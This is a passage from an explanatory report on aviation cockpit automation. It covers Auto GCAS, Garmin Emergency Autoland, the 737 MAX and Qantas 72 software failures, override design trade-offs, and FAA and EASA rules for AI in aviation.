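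The student woke up in time to take the controls, but Fighter Sweep notes that most pilots who pass out in this way are incapacitated for far longer. If the student had stayed unconscious, the aircraft would have been flying upright with nobody in control. Auto GCAS runs continuously, so it could presumably have pulled up again if the aircraft had started another dive, but it could not have landed the aircraft.

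Immediate handback has some advantages in a fighter, because the pilot may need to manoeuvre at once and a system that kept control while querying the pilot would break the rule against impeding the pilot. But a disoriented pilot gets the controls back with the same false sense of which way is up. The recovery leaves the aircraft upright and climbing, which gives the pilot time to check the instruments but does not ensure that the pilot does so.

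### The number of pilots saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the latest official count that gives both figures. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave these figures as minimums when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

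The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s, but those three are disputed. The Air Force Safety Center gave Popular Science details of each.

| Date and place | What happened | Height when the system responded | Lowest height |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016, Gulf of Mexico | The pilot heard an alert and pulled up | 1,540 feet | 1,430 feet |
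| June 2020, Alaska | The system pulled up | 13,520 feet above sea level | About 2,600 feet above the ground |
| March 2021, Pacific | The system pulled up | 4,520 feet | 1,730 feet |

The Safety Center counts all three as saves. Lockheed Martin counts only the one in Alaska, where the pilot was concentrating on a display while the aircraft rolled partly upside down and its nose dropped. The company relied on a separate Department of Defense review and lacked the data to analyse the F-22 incidents in its usual way.

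Counting an incident as a save requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered without the system. In the 2016 incident, the pilot was descending at 9,400 feet a minute and would have reached the water in about 10 seconds. The pilot might have noticed in time without the alert. The case for counting the 2021 incident seems stronger, because the F-22 was diving at 42° and about 800 miles an hour and was less than 6 seconds from the sea.

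The Air Force Research Laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Koltai and colleagues describe this figure as a design aim based on past accidents. It is not a success rate in service, which would require counting the crashes the system failed to prevent. Even so, a dozen aircraft saved is far better evidence than there is for any of the experimental assistants, because the pilots of those aircraft were really disoriented or unconscious.

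### What pilots think of it

Koltai et al. and Lyons et al. each interviewed 15 test pilots and report that the pilots saw the lack of false alarms as the main reason to trust the system. Neither team gives a rate of nuisance activations. The two publications share most of their authors and probably used the same interviews, so they should not count as independent support.

The pilots began with less trust than they thought the system deserved, and gained trust as they flew with it. Eleven of them drew this change on a graph, and on average they were still slightly sceptical at the end. Most were comfortable with level 7 on a ten-level scale of automation, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey, however, strongly preferred automation that asks for consent before acting. The difference may arise because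 this system triggers with only 1.5 seconds left, which is too late for asking to be useful.

Three of the 15 pilots said having Auto GCAS would change the way they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower. If many pilots flew lower because of the system, it would cause some of the danger it then removed. Several others thought their colleagues would benefit from the system but that they would not need it themselves, which could lead them to switch it off.

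These pilots had helped test the system before it entered service, so they were unusually well informed but may have been biased in its favour. Fighter Sweep later interviewed current and former F-16 pilots informally and found none who disliked it. The armed forces keep extending its use. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

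### How Emergency Autoland takes over

Garmin's system instead lands the aircraft, because an incapacitated pilot in a small civil aircraft may not recover during the flight. It was inspired by an accident in October 1999, in which a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. The two pilots did not answer air traffic control for nearly four hours, and all six people on board died when the jet crashed in South Dakota. Garmin made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016, according to The Air Current, an aviation news publication. In 2020, the single-engined Piper M600 became the first aircraft approved with the system.

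Emergency Autoland can start in several ways:

- A pilot or passenger presses a dedicated button.
- The pilot does not interact with the aircraft for a certain time.
- The cabin loses pressure and the aircraft's Emergency Descent Mode, which automatically brings it down to thicker air, has been active for a sustained period.
- The aircraft does not recover from a manoeuvre, according to Aerospace America.

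The second trigger resembles the crew alertness monitors on airliners. It can detect an unconscious pilot but not a startled one who is pulling on the controls.

Once active, the system uses the autopilot and an automatic throttle to keep the wings level and hold speed, or to climb if there is high ground nearby. Meanwhile, it chooses an airport based on runway length and width, wind and rain, remaining fuel, and any terrain or obstacles on the way. Garmin wanted this choice to follow an explainable algorithm. The system also announces the emergency by radio and shows the passengers information on the screens.

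Near the airport, the system lowers the flaps and landing gear. It then lands, steers along the centre of the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. Phil Straub, an executive vice president at Garmin, told The Air Current that crosswind landings were particularly challenging because pilots correct for the wind in intuitive ways that are hard to turn into software.

Anyone who presses the autopilot disconnect button cancels Garmin's automatic landing, as AVweb's *First Autoland-Equipped Aircraft FAA Certified* explains. Garmin worried that frightened passengers might press it by accident, so it had them talk to air traffic control through a touchscreen, which keeps their hands away from the flight controls.

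A pilot who cancels the takeover gets full control immediately, whatever their condition and wherever the aircraft is. This follows the principle that the pilot decides, but it would also let a confused pilot cancel at 200 feet.

### The landing of 20 December 2025

The system made its first real emergency landing with two pilots aboard, neither of them incapacitated. They were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, out of Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* gives the fullest account, including a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation.

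As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

The system then began broadcasting on the emergency frequency and to the airport's control tower that the pilot was incapacitated. One message gave the runway and the predicted time to landing, 19 minutes. Ryan Barstad, a pilot who had just left the same airport, heard several of these messages. He then heard a person, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say that they had lost cabin pressure. After a couple of calls, the voice stopped.

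Another pilot in the area, Max Trescott, recorded one of the King Air's crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Someone else replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The tower controller therefore treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. The controller cleared it to land on any runway, in case the pilots could hear, and told another aircraft that the airport was closed.

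The King Air flew a wide circle to the south-east, lined up with the runway it had announced, and landed at about 2:20 p.m. Nobody was hurt. The next day, pilots flew it to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet.

The operator said that the crew chose to leave the system on. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. The crew could not take back the radio without also cancelling the automatic flying, and they judged that cancelling would add to the uncertainty. The operator said they were ready to fly by hand if the system malfunctioned.

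This was probably a reasonable decision, but the evidence for it is one-sided. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account, so their reasons come only from their employer. A reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* said that the aircraft had stayed at 18,000 feet for ten minutes without cabin pressure, although lower ground lay in another direction, and suggested that fear itself might have incapacitated the crew. This is speculation, but nobody measured the pilots' condition during the flight, so neither the system nor the controller could determine whether they were capable or unconscious.

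### Why certification assumed an incapacitated crew

Airliners have been landing automatically in fog for decades. The standards for those systems require suitable landing aids at the airport and two or three copies of important equipment. Garmin thought that meeting all these standards would make its system too expensive for small aircraft, which often use small airports.

Garmin argued for lower reliability standards because Autoland would fly only when the pilot could not, a situation Straub called "post-catastrophic". EASA and the FAA broadly accepted the argument. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* notes that the agency had worked with the FAA and Garmin on certification since 2017. Neither Garmin nor the FAA told The Air Current which requirements had been relaxed.

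Some illustrative figures show why the argument depends on who is in the cockpit. Suppose Autoland crashed in 1 percent of the emergencies in which it took over. Suppose also that without it, an aircraft with unconscious pilots would always crash, while two capable pilots handling a pressure failure by hand would crash 0.1 percent of the time.

| Who is in the cockpit | Risk of a crash without Autoland | Risk of a crash with Autoland |
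|---|---|---|
| Unconscious pilots | 100% | 1% |
| Capable pilots who do not monitor it | 0.1% | 1% |
| Capable pilots who catch nine failures in ten | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The same system makes the first flight a hundred times safer and the second ten times more dangerous. In the third case, the risk returns to its original level only because the pilots monitor the system well.

Pilots need to know what the system can and cannot do to monitor it well. The Air Current found that the King Air's flight manual supplement describes Autoland only in general terms and gives little information about how it might fail. It was also unclear whether any operator had developed formal training for pilots who stay awake during an automatic landing.

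The December flight exposed two limits in particular. The first concerns the radio, which a conscious crew needs to explain the emergency and hear about other traffic. The King Air's crew could not do this properly, and the automatic messages told everyone that the pilots were incapacitated. The UK Civil Aviation Authority had already sent a safety notice on the system to airports, air traffic controllers and pilots in October 2024, because others have to make room for an aircraft that may not respond to instructions.

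Autoland also cannot go around. If a vehicle drove onto the runway, a conscious pilot would have to notice it, cancel the system and start the climb by hand. The pilot would then have full control close to the ground, at the start of a go-around, the manoeuvre that ended in the accident at Minocqua. The flight manual supplement does not mention this limit, so a pilot might wait for the system to climb away.

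The wording of the approval is open to some interpretation. The manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation and prohibits its use in normal operations. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may also activate it. On that reading, a badly startled pilot could be entitled to press the button. The King Air's operator relied on a different rule, which allows a pilot to depart from any regulation to the extent an emergency requires.

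The FAA opened an investigation, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the NTSB had too. Neither agency appears to have published findings by early December 2026. The FAA has said it might update training and procedures, and Garmin has said it would look for improvements. An obvious improvement would be to let the crew use the radio without cancelling the landing.

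### New approvals in 2026

Regulators have continued to approve the system for more aircraft despite the unanswered questions. In September 2026, Pilatus announced that the FAA and EASA had certified it for the PC-12 PRO, its single-engine turboprop. Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, reports that the final test flights covered the whole sequence, from activation to engine shutdown. Pilatus had been delivering the aircraft since 2025 with the system installed but not yet approved for use.

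This version also starts when the pilot is inactive or someone presses a button, and Pilatus presents it mainly as protection against incapacitation. The announcement does not mention a go-around or a way for conscious pilots to keep control of the radio. In Europe, EASA had already approved Autoland for installation on some existing King Airs in March 2025, according to AIN's *EASA OKs Garmin Autoland, Autothrottle for King Air 200s* (2025).

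### Either system after the lightning strike

Neither system would suit the pilot whose aircraft is struck by lightning at 1,500 feet. Suppose the aircraft had a version of Auto GCAS that acted when 1.5 seconds of time margin remained, and the startled pilot doubled the descent rate ten seconds after the strike. If stopping the descent takes 300 feet, the system would not act until the aircraft was at 335 feet, about 55 seconds after the strike. It would stop the descent 35 feet above the ground and then return control to a pilot who might still be confused.

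The same rule would also interrupt a normal approach at about 318 feet, unless the system recognised that the pilot meant to land. A late trigger works well for a fighter because the aircraft can climb away hard and a low pass is often intentional. On final approach, the assistant needs to act earlier, with much less evidence that the pilot is impaired.

Emergency Autoland would probably not start by itself, since the cabin has not lost pressure and the pilot is moving the controls. The pilot could press the button but, if startled, might not think of it. Like Garmin's ESP, the system could fail along with the autopilot. If it did work, the aircraft could land without a handback, so the pilot would not have to recover by any particular moment. This would be a large advantage over every design that returns control in stages.

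## Wrong takeovers, pilot override and final authority

Auto GCAS and Emergency Autoland have mostly acted in real emergencies. An assistant can also take control when there is no emergency, because a sensor has failed or its designers overlooked a possibility. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents and Qantas flight 72 are well-documented airliner examples. In both cases, the software acted on false data and moved the controls against the pilots' wishes, although it was never meant to rescue a startled pilot.

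### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of a system that improves how the aircraft handles in pitch at certain speeds and angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, while the pilots were flying by hand.

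The FAA (2020) found that false readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor had activated MCAS in the accidents. On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor was a replacement with a 21-degree error that nobody had noticed, according to Bellamy (2019).

The pilots could raise the nose again with electric trim switches. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, which gave another nose-down command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If each command moved it 2.5 units and the pilots reversed only 1.5, for example, the stabiliser would be 4 units out of place after four rounds. The error could grow until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevators, the hinged surfaces that respond to the control column.

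The pilots could also stop MCAS completely with two switches that cut off the electric trim, but only after working out that the trim was the problem. Bellamy reports that pilots had no training or briefing on MCAS. The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the previous day's flight but landed safely. A third pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit and seems to have been crucial in helping the crew, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

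Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Ethiopia's preliminary accident report indicates that the crew of flight 302 overrode MCAS by cutting off the electric trim, but this did not restore control of the aircraft, and they found that they could not trim it by hand. Near the end of the flight they used the electric trim again, and MCAS gave another nose-down command about five seconds later.

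AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the original safety analysis also assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. In the radar experiment described earlier, three seconds was barely enough for people to start a simple task, and diagnosing an unfamiliar failure amid several alarms is much harder.

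Boeing changed each part of the design that the FAA had identified as a problem.

| Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares two sensors |
| MCAS could activate again after each trim input | MCAS activates once per high-angle event |
| Repeated commands could overwhelm the elevators | A limit preserves enough elevator movement for the pilots |
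| The sensor-disagreement alert worked only with an optional display | The alert works on every 737 MAX |
| One very rare computer failure required a timely response from the crew | A monitor detects and stops wrong stabiliser commands |

The FAA also decided that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The same principle should apply to an emergency assistant, because the pilot who would have to correct its mistakes may be startled.

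### Qantas flight 72

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, software can reject the reading that differs from the other two. The Airbus A330 has three sources of angle-of-attack data, but on 7 October 2008 the software on one A330 still acted on a false reading.

ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, explains how this happened. Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The flight control computers normally used the average of the first two angle-of-attack readings. If one of these differed greatly from the other readings, the computers followed three rules:

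1. Ignore the current readings and use the last valid value for 1.2 seconds.
2. Reject the faulty unit if its reading stays wrong for more than 1 second.
3. Otherwise, accept the readings again after the 1.2 seconds.

The first spike ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit, and a second was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers accepted it as valid. In Airbus's reconstruction, the false reading was 50.6° and the correct one was 2.3°, so the average was

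(50.6° + 2.3°) ÷ 2 ≈ 26°.

The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall, moving the elevators 10° to push the nose down. The captain pulled back immediately, but his sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft descended 690 feet before it began returning to its cruising altitude. The sudden movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

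A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and this time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The crew were also getting false stall and overspeed warnings that they could not silence. The captain flew by hand to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

It was the only known case of this design flaw changing an aircraft's flight path in more than 28 million flight hours, which was rare enough to meet the certification requirements. Airbus's peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations had not revealed the flaw. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

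The pilots of the 737 MAX could trim against MCAS, while the Qantas captain briefly had no control over pitch. Yet everyone on the Qantas flight survived. Altitude helped, but the A330's software also limited how long the false command could last, whereas MCAS could keep adding to its own error. Airbus later simulated the A330 fault just above 500 feet at approach speeds, and the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

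### Hard and soft limits

The A330's stall protection is a hard limit, which the pilot cannot exceed in normal operation. A soft limit resists the pilot but can be overridden with more force. On the Boeing 777, for example, the control wheel pushes back when the aircraft banks beyond about 35°, but a pilot who pushes harder can bank further. Garmin's ESP also has soft limits.

Hard limits suit a startled pilot because they require little precision. A pilot who suddenly sees a hill ahead can pull the sidestick all the way back without judging where the stall begins. A soft limit is less reliable after a startle because a tense pilot may overpower it by accident.

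The argument for soft limits is that an aircraft can sometimes survive more than its normal limits allow. Airliners typically have a limit of 2.5 g, but certification rules require the structure to withstand one and a half times that load, or 3.75 g, without breaking. By the formula used earlier for Auto GCAS, an aircraft in a 20° dive at 300 knots would lose about 320 feet pulling out at 2.5 g and 175 feet at 3.75 g. For a pilot about to hit the ground, saving those 145 feet would be worth the risk of bending the wing.

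In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover and landed safely despite heavy damage. A hard 2.5 g limit might have prevented that recovery, but a hard limit on bank angle might have kept the aircraft from rolling into the dive.

When the data are wrong, a pilot can override a soft limit but has to wait for a hard limit to disengage. Hard limits can also disappear when the pilot most needs them. Air France 447, also an A330, lost its stall protection when its speed readings failed.

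### Who should have the final say

Supporters of a permanent override argue that the person responsible for a flight must be able to control it. The Qantas accident supports a more practical argument, that designers cannot foresee every failure. The computers accepted a false reading, but the captain noticed that his own display was fluctuating while the others were steady, and he flew using the steady ones.

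Some developers of cockpit AI endorse this principle. Kairós Aeroespacial, whose software helps crews compare options, says "the pilot remains the decision-maker" (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). This is easy to promise because the software only gives advice.

Opponents of a permanent pilot override point out that the pilot may be confused, unconscious or slumped on the controls. EASA (2026) includes override in its description of a workable human role, but also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

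Pilots' unions prefer another safeguard, a second pilot. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) welcomes automation that supports two pilots but argues that it "cannot compensate for the only one remaining pilot in the flight deck". A second pilot can correct a confused colleague or a faulty machine, but many light aircraft fly with only one pilot and so lack this safeguard.

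A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose the assistant is flying and the pilot demands control. Let e be the probability that the assistant is making a dangerous mistake, and p the probability that the pilot cannot fly safely. Giving way does harm if the assistant is right and the pilot is unfit, which has a probability of (1 − e)p. Refusing does harm if the assistant is wrong and the pilot is fit, which has a probability of e(1 − p). If both outcomes are equally bad and the two probabilities are independent, the assistant should give way when

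e(1 − p) > (1 − e)p,

which simplifies to

e > p.

The pilot should therefore get control whenever the assistant is more likely to be wrong than the pilot is to be unfit. But an assistant with false data may have no sign that it is likely to be wrong. MCAS, for example, relied on one sensor and had nothing to compare it with. Designers therefore have to settle much of the question of who gets control in advance, by choosing what kind of override to provide.

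### Testing the compromises

An override could require a deliberate sequence, such as two separate presses of a button. A pilot slumped on the stick is unlikely to press a button twice, but their weight could press on the stick for minutes, which would satisfy the two seconds of steady pressure suggested earlier.

The assistant could also require the pilot to answer a question correctly before handing over control. A correct answer is better evidence that the pilot is alert, but it takes longer. If answering took 8 seconds while the assistant was wrongly descending at 1,400 feet a minute, the aircraft would lose 187 feet before the pilot got control. The Qantas crew described the constant alarms as a significant distraction, and a question would have added to the distraction.

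The next table compares the options over 10,000 emergency takeovers in which 10 percent of the pilots are unfit. All the figures are illustrative.

| Override | Unfit pilots who cancel a correct takeover | Fit pilots who stop a wrong takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Single press | 10% | 90% |
| Deliberate sequence | 5% | 85% |
| Correct answer | 2% | 50%, because many answer too late |

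A bad outcome occurs when an unfit pilot cancels a correct takeover or a fit pilot fails to stop a wrong one. The number of bad outcomes depends on how often the assistant is wrong.

| Override | Wrong 0.1% of the time | Wrong 1% of the time | Wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 90 | 450 |
| Single press | 101 | 108 | 140 |
| Deliberate sequence | 51 | 63 | 115 |
| Correct answer | 24 | 65 | 244 |

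No override is the best option if the assistant is wrong in only one of a thousand takeovers, but the worst if it is wrong in one of twenty. The deliberate sequence is safer when the error rate is unknown, because it never does very badly.

To show with 95 percent confidence that an assistant makes a mistake in fewer than 0.1 percent of takeovers, its developers would need about 3,000 takeovers without a mistake. Auto GCAS has about a dozen recognised saves, and Emergency Autoland made its first real emergency landing only in December 2025. Simulations could supply thousands more takeovers, but they would include only the failures that designers think of.

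Limiting the assistant's authority would make the choice of override less critical. The redesigned MCAS has to leave the pilots enough elevator movement to control the aircraft, so a slow response to a wrong command should no longer be fatal. But an assistant flying for an unconscious pilot needs full authority, so this limit cannot apply in every emergency.

### Pilot authority and AI assurance in the United States

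Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations gives final authority over an aircraft to a person, the pilot in command, who is directly responsible for operating it. The section also contains the emergency exception that the King Air's operator relied on.

Section 91.3 does not mention automation, so it neither forbids an automatic takeover nor requires every system to have an override. Override requirements come from equipment rules, such as the one requiring that airliner pilots have a quick way to disconnect the autopilot. Section 91.3 also does not specify who holds the final authority when a lone pilot is unconscious.

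The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out how the agency plans to evaluate AI in aviation. It distinguishes learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. It favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. It also advises against treating AI like a person, so that responsibility stays with humans. The roadmap does not authorise any system.

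### Europe's levels of AI

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA classifies systems by how they divide authority between the AI and the human. It has since added a Level 0 for background analysis with no link to decisions.

| Level | What the AI does | Human authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Provides information or helps with a decision | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the human's direction | Full |
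| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the human can step in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without human supervision | None |

At EASA's Level 2, the human must be able to override the system at any time. An assistant that took over from a startled pilot but allowed an override might therefore fit Level 2B. If the same assistant could also fly for an unconscious pilot, nobody on board would be supervising it during that time. EASA assigns each system the highest level it can reach and tells developers to assume the higher level if in doubt, so this assistant would probably belong in Level 3, which the 2024 guidance does not cover.

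EASA's own example, an imaginary co-pilot called Proxima, is less clear. Proxima helps a lone airline pilot who loses the autopilot during an approach to Frankfurt, much like the pilot in the lightning example. It can detect that the pilot is incapacitated and intervene "where appropriate", yet EASA places it in Level 2B because the pilot can override it. In the scenario, the pilot flies by hand until landing, while Proxima can handle navigation, the radio and the failure.

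The safety limits are a bigger obstacle than the levels. Aviation software has a development assurance level, from A down to E. Level A covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and level B covers those whose failure could be hazardous. EASA will initially accept systems that learn from labelled examples only if their learned parts do not need level A or B, and it does not let developers reduce the level for those parts. The ATSB classed the effect of the Qantas fault as hazardous, so a learned system that could move the controls as abruptly would fall outside EASA's initial limits.

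The 2024 guidance also excludes systems that keep learning in service and systems that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

### Proposed European rules

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI. They cover systems that assist or work with people and, according to EASA, respond to the European Union's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reports that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

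In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of new technical guidance that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay, describes two ideas in the draft that could matter for emergency takeovers. An independent system could stand in for a human supervisor, and an AI that made flying safer overall could qualify for a lower assurance level, except where a failure could be catastrophic. The second idea would give a startle assistant some credit for the accidents it prevented.

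EASA's work on single-pilot flying has also increased interest in such assistants. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the risks of single-pilot flying for the agency in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*. According to AIN, EASA based its negative conclusion on "the current cockpit design", so better equipment could change it. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants first, including systems that monitor the pilot's health and autonomous safety backups. EASA is asking for much of what an emergency assistant would do, but its limits keep learned software out of the most critical part of the job.

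None of the US or European documents gives a learning system general permission to take the controls from an airline pilot.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Would it permit a takeover by a learning system? |
|---|---|---|
| US section 91.3 | In force | It neither forbids nor authorises one |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | No, it authorises no systems |
| EASA's 2024 guidance | Not binding | Possibly, with an override and if a failure would be less than hazardous |
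| EASA's 2025 proposal | Not yet adopted | Possibly, for systems under human supervision |
| EASA's 2026 draft guidance | Draft | It explores Level 3 but authorises nothing |

EASA can still approve individual designs, and it already applies its guidance to certification projects through special conditions. The easiest design to approve would probably use learned software only to estimate the pilot's condition and give advice. Conventional software with fixed rules would monitor the flight path, decide whether to take over and fly the aircraft. A false startle reading could then cause an unnecessary prompt but not a sudden dive. The drawback is that the software would take over later. In the lightning example, the trigger based only on the flight path acted almost 9 seconds after the one that also used the pilot's condition.
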